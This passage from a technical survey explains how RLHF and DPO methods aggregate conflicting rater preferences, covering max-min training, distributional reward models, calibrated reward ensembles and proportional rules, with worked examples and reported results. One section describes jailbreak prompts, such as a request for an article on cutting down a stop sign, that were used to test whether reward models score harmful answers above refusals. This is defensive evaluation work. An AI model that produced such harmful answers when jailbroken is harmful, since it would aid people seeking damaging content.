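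Exact recovery is much more demanding, but Shirali and colleagues show that it is possible when one rater of every type judges every pair and the developer trains only on unanimous verdicts. In the running example, a rater from A and a rater from B would both choose X 8% of the time (0.8 × 0.1) and both choose Y 18% of the time (0.2 × 0.9). Most unanimous verdicts are therefore for Y, which also has the higher average reward if the groups count equally and the members of each group share the same values, differing only by chance. The method works because, under Bradley–Terry, the odds that a unanimous verdict is for X depend on the sum of the groups' reward differences.

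The other 74% of pairs are unused. Shirali and colleagues proved that with more than three types of rater, any loss that trains the policy directly and reliably finds the best policy must discard every pair on which raters disagree. A developer can avoid discarding them by training a separate reward model for each type of rater and averaging the models' scores, but this requires training and storing several models.

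In a test on Llama-3-8B, researchers simulated three types of rater, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. They resampled each set of judgements until all three types agreed, which would be expensive with real people. Training on these unanimous judgements raised agreement with the true average reward from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models, and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO.

These methods also infer the strength of a preference from how consistently people choose. A careful rater with a mild preference can look the same as a careless rater with a strong one. If members of B were more careful than members of A, the estimated average would give B's preferences too much weight.

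### The case for a single reward

Developers often don't know which group a user belongs to, and some questions should have the same answer for everyone. Shirali and colleagues suggest that a shared policy may be better where a widely accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. If X and Y were different doses of a medicine, a system that matched the split in opinion would randomly recommend X to some patients and Y to others. A single reward with a small β gives a consistent default that developers can test and users can learn to expect.

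Majority rule also gives more people the answer they prefer. The following figures compare a system that always gives X with one that gives X 59% of the time.

| People who receive their preferred answer | Always X | X 59% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 55% |
| Group B | 10% | 43% |
| Population | 59% | 52% |

Matching the division of opinion helps B considerably, but each person in A loses nearly as much as each person in B gains, and A is more than twice as large. This is a strong argument for X when people must share one answer and have roughly equal stakes, but a much weaker one when stakes are unequal, as in the Pell Grant case. Giving extra weight to strong preferences risks catering to the people with the most extreme ones, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. Borda count limits each person's influence, but it still gives people reasons to misreport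 their preferences.

A single reward model can also score a compromise highest. Suppose the population is 70% A and 30% B, and answer Z explains the reasons for both X and Y. If 60% of A and nobody in B prefer X to Z, while 80% of A and half of B prefer Z to Y, then Z wins about 65% of its comparisons, X about 51% and Y 35%, so Z gets the highest score. This can happen only if the dataset includes an answer like Z, which is more likely when the answers are deliberately varied, as in Community Alignment.

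## Training for the group served worst

Reweighting fixes each group's influence before training starts. Max-min training adjusts it along the way, according to how well the system currently serves each group. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, took the idea from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, under which a society should make its worst-off member as well off as possible. Their objective is to find the policy π that maximises

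(the lowest of the groups' expected rewards under π) − β × (drift from the starting model)

### How the algorithm works

The developer fits a separate reward model to each group's comparisons. In each round of training, the policy generates answers, every group's reward model scores them, and the developer finds the group with the lowest average score. One step of reinforcement learning then moves the policy towards that group's preferences. The lowest-scoring group can change from round to round.

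In the running example, each group's less-liked answer gets a reward of zero, and its preferred answer gets a reward equal to the log-odds of the group's choices. That reward is log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 for A, which prefers X, and log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20 for B, which prefers Y. If the policy gives X with probability p, A's expected reward is 1.39p and B's is 2.20(1 − p).

If the starting model gives X half the time, group A's reward is 0.69 and group B's is 1.10. A is the group served worst, even though it is the majority, so the first updates favour X. Once the model gives X more than 61% of the time, B is served worst and the updates favour Y. The policy therefore settles at p = 2.20/(1.39 + 2.20) ≈ 61%, where both groups have a reward of 0.85.

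From this starting model, training for the group served worst produces X 61% of the time for any β below about 3. The calculation doesn't use population shares, so the figure would be the same whether B made up 30% of the population or 1%. Standard training with population weights produced X 97% of the time when β was 0.1.

When group labels are missing, Chakraborty and colleagues infer the groups from the raters' choices. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. In each round, the developer assigns every rater to the model that gives the highest probability to all of that rater's choices, then retrains each model on the choices of its assigned raters. The rounds continue until the groups stop changing. In a test with 60 raters simulated by GPT-4, split evenly between two sets of preferences, the procedure had sorted every rater correctly after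 the fourth round. The procedure needs several comparisons from each rater. If each rater chose only once between X and Y, it could only separate the 730 who chose X from the 270 who chose Y, which would not recover groups A and B.

In a small test, 80% of simulated raters preferred film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% preferred short ones. Training with a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while max-min training produced positive, short ones. Unlike A and B, who want opposite things, these groups were easy to reconcile, because a review can be both positive and short.

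A larger test used the language model Tulu2-7B and three pairs of simulated groups. For the group that was the minority in the skewed datasets, the max-min model beat the original model in 60%, 56% and 56% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. A model trained with a single reward model won only 45–46% when the majority had ten times as many raters, but 52–54% when the groups were equal in size. The equal split is the fairer comparison because the max-min groups also seem to have been equal. With only 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about seven points, so the max-min model's advantage over the equal split could be due to chance.

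### Reweighting by loss

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, applied the same principle to DPO. Their method minimises the DPO loss of whichever group has the highest loss. Every group has a weight, and after each comparison the algorithm multiplies the weight of that rater's group by

exp(η × loss × N/N₉)

where η is a small constant, N is the total number of comparisons and N₉ is the number from that group. It rescales the weights to add up to one and uses them in the next update of the policy. Dividing by N₉ stops a group from falling behind merely because it supplied less data.

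Post-stratification corrects only for a group's size, but this method also adjusts for how hard the group's preferences are to learn. In simulations with two equally large groups, weighting by size changed nothing, while the adaptive weights lowered the worst group's loss. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers little when groups are balanced and their preferences are equally hard to learn.

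They also tested it on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using the small model Gemma-2B and a variant of the DPO loss. The method gave more weight to the two countries that the model handled worst at the start, and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served countries. But for each question, the training data treated a country's most popular option as the preferred answer, so it didn't represent the preferences of people there who chose a different one.

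The prompts in this method include the user's group. Ramesh and colleagues prove that the ideal policy then gives each group exactly what it would get if the model were trained on that group alone. In the running example with β = 1, members of A would see X 80% of the time and members of B would see it 10% of the time. The groups compete only because a real model has limited capacity and data. The method avoids the conflict when a system knows which group a user belongs to and may answer groups differently, but it does not determine what a shared answer should be.

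### Comparing satisfaction between groups

To find the group served worst, a developer has to compare rewards across groups, but preference comparisons provide no basis for doing so. Adding a constant to all of a group's scores leaves every Bradley–Terry prediction unchanged, but it can change which group appears worst off.

| How the scores are set | A's scores for X and Y | B's scores for X and Y | How often the max-min policy gives X |
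|---|---|---|---|
| Less-liked answer at zero | 1.39, 0 | 0, 2.20 | 61% |
| Midpoint at zero | 0.69, −0.69 | −1.10, 1.10 | 50% |
| Preferred answer at zero | 0, −1.39 | −2.20, 0 | 39% |
| Less-liked answer at zero, then one point added for B | 1.39, 0 | 1, 3.20 | 89% |
| Less-liked answer at zero, gaps rescaled to one | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 50% |

The first four rows fit the raters' choices equally well. The fourth could occur by accident, because standard training doesn't give two separately trained reward models the same zero point.

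If each group's less-liked answer is set to zero, B's stronger preference works against it, because each appearance of Y adds 2.20 to B's score and B needs fewer of them to match A. If the preferred answer is set to zero instead, the scores measure what each group loses when it doesn't get that answer, and the stronger preference works in B's favour. Rescaling both gaps to one removes strength of preference from the comparison. That may be reasonable, since the log-odds partly measure how consistently raters choose, not how much they care.

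*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) lists the egalitarian and utilitarian rules as sensitive to such changes of scale, and two bargaining rules, Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky, as unaffected by them. The Nash rule maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would get if they failed to agree. If each group's fallback is the answer it likes less, the product is 1.39p × 2.20(1 − p), which is highest at p = 50% however large the two gaps are. Without an agreed fallback, the Nash rule is also sensitive to added constants. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) criticises both the Nash and egalitarian rules for depending on how rewards are expressed.

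Using the starting model as the fallback would give it great influence over the result. If that model gives X half the time, any change makes A or B worse off, so the policy would stay at 50%, just as it would stay at 90% if the model gave X 90% of the time.

### When a group has little data

Max-min training depends on an accurate reward model for every group, and small groups supply the least training data. In the running example, ratings from B's 100 raters give an estimated gap between Y and X of 2.20, with a standard error of 0.33. Within one standard error of that estimate, the policy's rate of X ranges from 57% to 65%.

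With only ten raters from B, there is a 35% chance that all of them prefer Y. Their log-odds would then be infinite, and a reward model fitted to their choices would keep widening the gap between the rewards for Y and X until something else stopped it. Because a wider gap makes B look easier to satisfy, the policy would give X nearly every time, even though every rater from B preferred Y and the method was designed to protect the minority.

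*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) addresses this by letting groups share part of the reward model. When the film-review experiment was repeated for the paper, the two groups fared similarly under max-min training only once the minority reached about 20%. The paper's method assumes that a few underlying traits, such as a taste for accuracy or brevity, explain everyone's preferences. All the raters' comparisons train a shared layer that represents these traits, and each group has its own weights for combining them. The bound on the estimation error then shrinks with the square root of the size of the whole dataset rather than of the group's own data.

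In one test on school mathematics problems, the simulated majority valued correct, brief answers, and the minority valued correct answers with detailed, question-by-question reasoning. The win rates below are judged by the minority's preferences, with a max-min policy trained on the true scores as the opponent, so 50% would mean equal quality.

| Minority's share of the data | Separate reward models | Shared traits |
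|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.9% | 29.7% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 25.3% |
| 10% | 11.4% | 28.9% |
| 15% | 30.5% | 24.9% |
| 20% | 31.7% | 22.8% |

The largest gain from the shared layer is 20 percentage points, at a minority share of 5%. Above 10%, separate models did better, presumably because the minority then had enough data of its own and the shared layer restricted what its model could learn. The separate models did worse at 5% than at 1%, which suggests that chance differences between runs also matter. On film reviews, the shared layer helped at every minority share tested, by 0.8 to 7.5 points.

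Mukherjee and colleagues designed both tests so that the groups had a trait in common. With sharing, a model can learn what accuracy looks like from group A's data, but it still needs group B's data to learn B's views on questions where the two groups disagree.

### Noisy groups and group boundaries

A group can also have a low reward because its members have no clear preference. Suppose a third group, C, prefers X by 55% to 45%, perhaps because its raters are careless. If the less-liked answer has a reward of zero, X has a reward of only 0.20 for C, so C nearly always has the lowest reward. The max-min policy now gives X 92% of the time, even though B strongly prefers Y and C is nearly indifferent. If C's members chose entirely at random, C's reward would be zero under every policy, and training would never move away from the starting model.

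Methods that minimise the worst group's loss have a related weakness. If A had to share a policy with just one other group, which chose at random, the model would predict a 50–50 split between X and Y, because any other prediction would raise the random group's loss. The prediction would no longer reflect A's clear preference for X, and neither group would benefit.

One remedy is to minimise regret, which is the difference between a group's result and the best result it could have had. Regret excludes unavoidable loss, such as the loss from trying to predict random choices. In the example with A and the random group, the model would predict that 66% prefer X. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) constructs an example with one noiseless group and one noisy group, where the worst regret is 0.21 after training for the worst loss and 0.03 after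 training for regret. In simulations for *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024), raising the noise in some groups moved the worst-loss solution towards them but did not change the regret solution.

However, using regret assumes that all groups are equally satisfied when they get their preferred answer. For rewards, it is the same as setting the reward for each group's preferred answer to zero, so A and B would get X 39% of the time, with or without C. Using regret favours groups with strong preferences, whereas the original rule favours groups with weak ones. It also requires estimating the best result each group could have, and that estimate is unreliable for a small group.

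One advantage of max-min training over giving groups equal weight is that splitting A into two halves with identical opinions changes nothing, because the lowest reward stays the same. But suppose 65% of A's older half and 95% of its younger half prefer X. If the halves count as separate groups, X is worth only 0.62 to the older one, and the policy gives X 78% of the time. Splitting B instead, into halves of which 18% and 2% prefer X, would lower the figure to 52%. Each side therefore has a reason to ask that its least enthusiastic members be counted as a separate group, and people may also have a reason to misreport their preferences.

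When groups overlap, making every combination of attributes a separate group leaves most of them with very little data. Brodkey and colleagues instead keep the original, overlapping groups and measure how well a policy serves each one against the best single policy for that group's members. The number of comparisons their method needs grows slowly with the number of groups, but it doubles when the smallest group is half the size.

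A developer can set a minimum size for groups, or limit how much priority the worst-served group receives. Ramesh and colleagues suggest minimising a mixture, with weight χ on the worst group's loss and 1 − χ on the average loss. If this mixture is applied to rewards in the running example, with the average weighted by population share and no drift penalty, the model still gives X 61% of the time for any χ above about 12%, and every time for any lower χ. If B were 1% of the population, the threshold would be 38%, so a smaller group would need a larger χ to protect it.

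*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) places max-min at one end of a family of rules, with the simple average across groups at the other end and Nash welfare between them. *Projection Optimization* (2025) also treats max-min as the extreme setting of a broader method. Moving away from max-min does not necessarily favour the majority. With one value per group and the less-liked answer set at zero, the average is highest when the system always gives Y, because the gap between the two answers is larger for B. Nash welfare is highest when the system gives X half the time.

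### Normalising rewards within each group

A milder approach puts groups on a common scale without giving any of them priority. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) modifies Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, a "group" is a batch of answers to one prompt. The algorithm subtracts the batch's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the batch's standard deviation. It then makes answers with positive results more likely.

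The modified method, P-GRPO, uses the average and standard deviation of all the rewards seen so far for the user's preference group. Suppose a group's rewards have averaged 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and three new answers score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. GRPO gives these answers about −1.2, 0 and 1.2, so it discourages the first. P-GRPO gives them 1, 2 and 3, because all three score above the group's average.

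Wang and colleagues tested the method on predicting which of four films a person would watch next, with users sorted into ten groups by age, gender and occupation.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best- and worst-served groups |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| GRPO, normalised by group within each batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| Variational Preference Learning, which infers each user's preferences | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
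| P-GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

P-GRPO improved accuracy more clearly than it improved fairness. A version with a single running average for everyone had a gap of 10.1 points, slightly smaller than the gap with ten groups. The gap fell to 6.9 points with 20 groups but rose to 26.9 with 50, a rise that Wang and colleagues attribute to too little data in each group. When they replaced three-quarters of the group labels with random ones, the gap widened to 18.7 points.

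In this test the model saw each user's profile, so it could give different people different answers. If A and B had to share one policy, P-GRPO would rescale their preferences to the same strength, and each group's influence would then depend on how often it appeared in training. If the groups appeared in proportion to their population, A would have 70% of the weight and B 30%, so the policy would again favour X.

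## Keeping disagreement without group labels

Max-min training requires a group label for each rater, or enough choices from each rater to infer one. Anonymous comparisons still show how much raters disagree, and a developer can represent that disagreement in the reward model or the policy without knowing who holds which view.

### A spread of scores for each answer

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues developed, gives each answer a spread of scores instead of a single one. The spread stands for the range of values that different raters place on the answer. In the mean-and-variance version, the reward model produces an average score μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer. The chance that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is then

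Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. The developer fits both numbers by making the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Suppose the average scores of two answers are one point apart. If both answers have a standard deviation of 0.5, the formula predicts that 92% of raters prefer the higher-scoring one. If both have a standard deviation of 2, it predicts 64%. A Bradley–Terry model can fit a 64% majority only by moving the two scores closer together, so its scores can't distinguish a sharp division of opinion from a shared mild preference.

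The categorical version uses a fixed list of evenly spaced scores and estimates how likely an answer is to receive each one. To predict a choice, it draws a score for each answer at random and counts a tie as half a win. It can represent an answer that most people like and a few detest, which a bell curve cannot. In both versions, the spread of scores measures disagreement, so more data makes the spread more accurate but does not shrink it to zero.

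To summarise a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues adapt a measure from regression called explained variance:

r² = variance of the average scores / (variance of the average scores + average variance within answers)

An r² of 1 means that differences between the answers account for all the variation in scores. A low r² means that much of the variation comes from something missing from the data, such as who the rater was.

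The researchers first tried the method on artificial data in which each answer was a number between 0 and 1. Everyone valued numbers below 0.8 at face value. Above 0.8, half of the judgements valued a number at twice its face value and the other half valued it at zero. The models correctly produced wide spreads only above 0.8.

In a more realistic test, the researchers pooled the comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 project without marking which were about helpfulness and which were about harm.

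| Training data | r², mean-and-variance version | r², categorical version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both, unmarked | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the mixture. But 0.53 is the figure for mixed data in one version and for unmixed data in the other, so no fixed cut-off shows that a dataset contains a hidden conflict. A developer would need to compare the dataset with a similar one that has no conflict, and a developer without labels may not be able to find one.

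A small minority would also be harder to detect than this even mixture of two tasks. If two sides differ by a fixed amount, the variance within an answer is proportional to the product of their shares, which is 0.25 for a 50–50 split and 0.09 for 90–10. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend reading the answers with the widest spreads, which may reveal a conflict that does not show up in the overall figure.

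### What a cautious objective protects

With a spread of scores, a developer can train the policy to maximise a low point in it instead of the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the 1% quantile, the score that 99% of the distribution lies above. They tested it on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. Each prompt had one safe and one harmful answer, and they recorded how often each reward model scored the harmful one higher. They also checked how often each reward model agreed with raters about which of two ordinary replies was more helpful.

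| Reward model | Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, average score | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, 1% quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
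| Categorical, 1% quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

One prompt asked for a Wikipedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The standard model scored the article above a refusal. The distributional model also gave the article a higher average score, but with a wider spread, so the low end of its range fell below the refusal's. The improvement in the table came entirely from the cautious objective. When average scores were used instead, the distributional models did worse than the standard one.

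The same objective can protect a minority from an answer it strongly dislikes. In the earlier example, 90% of people value an answer at 1, the 10% it offends value it at −10, and everyone values the alternative at 0.5. If the reward model captured these values, the offensive answer's 1% quantile would be −10, so the cautious objective would choose the alternative. At the 20% quantile, the offensive answer would score 1 and win, as it does under standard training. The choice of quantile therefore sets the smallest share of raters that can block an answer. The 1% quantile would not protect a group that makes up 2% of the population but only 0.5% of the raters.

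Caution is less reliable when a minority needs an answer that most people would rather not see. Suppose that mentioning the Pell Grant is worth −1 to most students and 10 to poorer ones, and that leaving it out is worth 0 to everyone. The cautious objective leaves the grant out, because the lowest value of mentioning it is −1 and the lowest value of leaving it out is 0. If mentioning it is instead worth 0 to everyone, and leaving it out is worth 1 to most students and −10 to poorer ones, the cautious objective mentions the grant. Every student prefers the same answer by the same margin in both cases, so comparisons between the two answers cannot show which set of values is right.

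This is part of a wider problem with fitting spreads to comparisons. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that adding a constant to all the average scores in a mean-and-variance model leaves every predicted choice the same, as does multiplying all the averages and standard deviations by the same positive number. Neither change affects which of several answers has the best 1% quantile, but they make the size of a spread hard to interpret. Because raters only compare answers to the same prompt, the data also don't put different prompts on a common scale.

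Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two extra labels for each answer, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If an answer has an 84% chance of exceeding the first and a 50% chance of exceeding the second, its average score must be 1 and its standard deviation about 1. If the chances are 60% and 40%, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 2. The method outperformed the alternatives on four datasets with divided opinions. But the labels in those tests came from other reward models and AI judges, so they would leave out any minority view that those models did not reflect.

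A cautious objective also favours noncommittal answers. In the running example, 41% of the population prefer Y to X and 59% prefer X to Y. If both sides feel strongly, X and Y both have very low scores at the 1% quantile, and an answer that avoids the question scores higher.

### Reward functions that vote like the raters

A spread of scores describes each answer separately, so it does not show whether the people who dislike one answer also dislike another. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) preserves such patterns by training several reward functions, each of which ranks all the answers consistently. Each function has a weight, and the weights add up to one.

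For any pair of answers, let p be the share of raters who prefer the first, and let q be the total weight of the reward functions that score it higher. The set of functions is ε-pairwise calibrated if

average of (q − p)² ≤ ε

where the average covers prompts and pairs of answers that the starting model would write. In the running example with population weights, p is 59%. Five equally weighted functions, three of which score X above Y, would give a q of 60%.

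A separate reward function for every rater would match every split exactly, but the developer would have to learn each person's full preferences and run as many systems as there are raters. Halpern and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient algorithm can find a smaller set of reward functions that matches exactly, even for a single prompt with every split known.

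An approximate match takes few functions. For any ε, some set of 1/(4ε) equally weighted functions, rounded up, is ε-pairwise calibrated. The proof uses the preferences of k raters drawn at random. If a share p of the pool prefers an answer, the share among the k raters has a variance of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The squared error therefore averages at most 1/(4k) across draws, so at least one draw must have an error that small. For a typical error of ten percentage points, ε is 0.01 and 25 functions are enough, whether the pool has 1,000 raters or a million.

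However, a set of functions can have an average error of ten points and still ignore small groups. If 2% of people dissent on a question, a set with no function for them has a squared error of only 0.0004 on it. A random draw of 25 raters would include no dissenters 60% of the time.

A developer may want to remove functions that represent views nearly everyone rejects. Halpern and colleagues measure how often each function disagrees with a random rater on a random pair, and prove that removing the outliers can raise the set's typical error by only a limited amount. The guarantee is loose. If the typical error starts at one point, and an outlier is a function whose disagreement rate is more than seven points above six times the best possible function's rate, the guarantee allows a typical error of up to 21 points after pruning. The measure averages over all questions, so a group that dissents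 on only a few subjects is fairly safe, but a small group that disagrees with everyone else on most questions could lose its function.

### How well small sets match real disagreement

Halpern and colleagues built a set of reward models by training them one at a time. The first learned to predict the share of raters who preferred each answer. Each later model learned to predict the remaining errors, and the researchers then readjusted all the weights. They used four datasets with several judgements of each pair of answers, and trained eight models on each dataset, starting from Llama-3-8B. People made the judgements in all but PersonalLLM, which used scores from AI models instead.

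On new prompts, sets of two to four models often had noticeably lower error than the best possible single reward function, and the gains tapered off at around six models. The models also ranked sampled answers differently, which suggests they captured different preferences. They were most alike on the smallest dataset, which concerned summaries of Reddit posts.

The comparison with a single reward function is less demanding than it may appear, because the researchers treated that function as if it chose the majority's answer with certainty. On a question that divides people 59–41, this gives it a squared error of 0.41², or about 0.17, although an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict the 59% correctly. Several functions are useful mainly because a developer can train a separate policy on each one, and each policy will then answer from a consistent point of view. The experiments did not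 test this directly, because the researchers ranked sampled answers instead of training the policies.

Matching preferences on every pair of answers also leaves much about the population undetermined. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two populations rank three answers.

| Population | Rankings, best to worst | First choices (answers 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
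| First | One third each: 1-2-3, 2-1-3 and 3-1-2 | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| Second | Two thirds 1-2-3, one third 3-2-1 | 67%, 0%, 33% |

In both populations, two thirds prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two thirds prefer 1 to 3, and two thirds prefer 2 to 3. Reward functions copied from either population would therefore be perfectly calibrated to the same data. But if each policy gives the answer with the highest reward, and the system picks a policy at random according to the weights, answer 2 appears a third of the time for one population and never for the other. Two developers could therefore apply the method correctly to identical data and treat the people who favour answer 2 very differently.

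Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, examined a stricter requirement, in which a few equally weighted rankings must preserve the split of opinion between every pair of answers, up to rounding. They proved that with two or more output rankings, this can be impossible if there are at least two more people than output rankings. It is always possible when the answers lie along a single line and people prefer answers closer to their own ideal, as they might with summaries that differ only in length. Two other guarantees are always possible. One preserves how often each answer appears near the top, and the other ensures that if a large enough group agrees on its top few answers, in any order, a proportional number of the output rankings put those answers at the top. Both require raters to rank several answers instead of choosing between two.

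### Probability in proportion to support

Kim and colleagues set the policy's probabilities directly from the comparisons. Their aim is for each answer to appear about as often as people rank it first. As the two populations above show, comparisons do not reveal those shares, but they do limit them. People who rank an answer first prefer it to every alternative, so their share cannot exceed the answer's support in any comparison. The lowest of these percentages is the answer's upper bound, u. The rule gives the answer a probability of

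u / (sum of u over all the answers)

With population weights and only X and Y to choose from, the bounds are 59% and 41%. They add up to 100%, so the system gives X 59% of the time and Y 41% of the time.

A third answer makes the estimate less exact. An earlier example added answer Z, which explains the reasons for both X and Y, and 58% of the population prefer Z to X while 71% prefer Z to Y. The first choices below are from one possible population that fits all of these figures.

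| Answer | Lowest support, u | People who rank it first | Probability under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 42% (against Z) | 42% | 33% |
| Y | 29% (against Z) | 29% | 22% |
| Z | 58% (against X) | 29% | 45% |

Kim and colleagues measure proportionality by dividing each answer's probability by the share of people who rank it first, then taking the lowest result. A score of 1 means every answer gets its full share, and 0 means some people's favourite never appears. The score here is 0.78. It cannot be lower than one divided by the sum of the bounds, a minimum that a developer can calculate from the comparisons alone.

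No method that uses only comparisons can do well for every possible population. Suppose there are M answers and people split 50–50 on every pair. The data gives no reason to favour any answer, so the safest policy gives each a probability of 1/M. But half the population might all rank one answer first and the other half rank it last. The policy would then score 2/M, or 0.1 for 20 answers.

Kim and colleagues tested the new rule on 100,000 comparisons drawn from 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films in the MovieLens dataset. They measured how often people would prefer the recommended film to one chosen at random. The rate was 77.8% for standard training, 77.1% for Nash learning and 59.9% for the new rule. Standard training and Nash learning both had a proportionality score of 0, while the new rule scored 0.487. This means that if 10% of people ranked a film first, the new rule would recommend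 it at least 4.9% of the time.

That is a large loss in average satisfaction, since choosing films at random would give a win rate of 0.5. A high proportionality score can also be misleading, because a random choice can score well when favourites are widely scattered. If no film were the favourite of more than 10% of people, giving all 20 films an equal chance would score at least 0.5. The win rate is therefore important evidence that the rule learned something about people's tastes.

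The rule gave weaker results when applied to a language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. In the first test below, 1,000 simulated people ranked ten colours. In the other two, GPT-4.1 supplied the choices of two simulated groups, one making up 80% of the population and the other 20%. The groups differed in the level of expertise they wanted in one test and in whether they liked a friendly style in the other. The win rates are against the original model.

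| Test | Win rate, proportional rule | Win rate, DPO | Proportionality, proportional rule | Proportionality, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 0.616 | 0.857 | 0.088 | 0.000 |
| Expertise | 0.761 | 0.770 | 0.143 | 0.132 |
| Style | 0.840 | 0.848 | 0.501 | 0.379 |

On expertise, the rule and DPO were almost equally far from proportional. On colours, the rule did better than DPO but still gave at least one group less than a tenth of its share. In a separate calculation with similar random rankings of 20 options, the rule's guaranteed score averaged 0.336. Much of the shortfall therefore seems to come from training the language model to follow the rule. For the last two tests, GPT-4.1 also classified each answer by the group it suited, which Kim and colleagues say introduced noise. They describe the results as initial evidence that the method works at scale.

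### Majorities and compromises

A proportional policy cannot always choose the answer that beats every other in a majority vote. Between X and Y, the majority prefers X, so a rule that always chose the majority winner would give Y a probability of 0. The 41% who prefer Y would then get none of their share, which fails even the weakest definition of proportionality.

Kim and colleagues let a developer choose a point between the two by giving each answer a probability proportional to

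u × exp(γu)

where γ is zero or more. At γ = 0, X appears 59% of the time. It appears 63% of the time at γ = 1 and 90% at γ = 10, and as γ grows further the policy approaches always giving the majority winner. In the film test, raising γ lifted the win rate from 0.599 to 0.778 and lowered proportionality from 0.487 to 0.

Because of this conflict, the proportional rule can pass over a good compromise. Majorities prefer Z to both X and Y, but the rule picks X or Y 55% of the time. Kim and colleagues' measure of proportionality counts only first choices, so it treats someone who ranks Z a close second as getting nothing when Z is chosen. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) also criticizes counting only first choices. The proportional rule is therefore easier to defend for questions of taste, where people gain from variety, than for questions where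 most of them could accept the same answer.

### What a manipulating group can gain

People who favour X could try to raise its probability by misreporting their other preferences. In the population above, 42% rank X first, Z second and Y last. If they all claimed to prefer Y to Z, support for Z against Y would fall from 71% to 29%. Z's bound would then fall from 58% to 29%, Y's would rise from 29% to 41%, and X's probability would rise from 33% to about 38%.

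Kim and colleagues proved a limit on such gains. If w is the share of people who rank an answer first, those people cannot push its probability above

u / (u + 1 − w)

which is itself never more than (w + 1)/2. For X, the first limit is 42% and the second is 71%. The limit exists because everyone else still reports their own favourite, which stops the other answers' bounds from falling below their true first-choice shares. The group also has nothing to gain by misreporting its own first choice. By contrast, Kim and colleagues give an example in which a group of 45% lies about its second choice under standard training, and its favourite goes from never appearing to appearing every time.

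In the film test, a group that misreported its preferences raised the probability of its favourite by an average of 0.061 under standard training and 0.012 under Nash learning. With γ set to 1, the average gain under the new rule was below 0.001. The guarantee limits the gain from misreporting but doesn't eliminate it. It covers one group acting alone and defines gain only by how often that group's favourite appears.

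### Choosing one person's view at random

A simpler way to achieve exact proportionality is to draw one person at random and give that person's favourite answer. Social choice theorists call this rule random dictatorship. Everyone has the same chance of being drawn, so an answer that 29% of people rank first appears 29% of the time. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's report matters only if they are drawn, and an honest report then produces the answer they want.

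The rule is fair because of these equal chances. A permanent minority that would lose every majority vote gets its way in proportion to its size, and nobody has to decide which groups to recognise. Dividing group A in two leaves the probabilities unchanged, whereas it would change them if every group had equal weight.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show that a developer could build such a lottery into one model instead of keeping a separate model for each person. The single model gives each person the same expected benefit as the lottery if each person's values are a weighted sum of known features of the answers, as they assume. They also prove that the lottery is strategyproof, meaning that no one gains by lying about their preferences, and that it gives people what they want when they all agree.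 In their framework, however, a separate majority vote on each two-answer question is also strategyproof, so this property is not a reason to prefer the lottery to a vote.

Random dictatorship ignores how strongly people feel. If 90% of people slightly prefer an answer that deeply offends the other 10%, that answer appears 90% of the time. Making the minority's dislike a hundred times stronger would not change anyone's first choice, so the harm has no upper limit. A dangerous view that 1% of people hold would also appear in 1% of the answers, unless the developer excluded it in advance.

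The rule also needs to know what people rank first. Kim and colleagues point out that no method can recover this from pooled comparisons, since their two example populations have different first choices but identical comparisons. A developer could instead ask each rater to pick the best of several answers, without recording anything about the rater's background. The data would still cover only the answers raters were shown.

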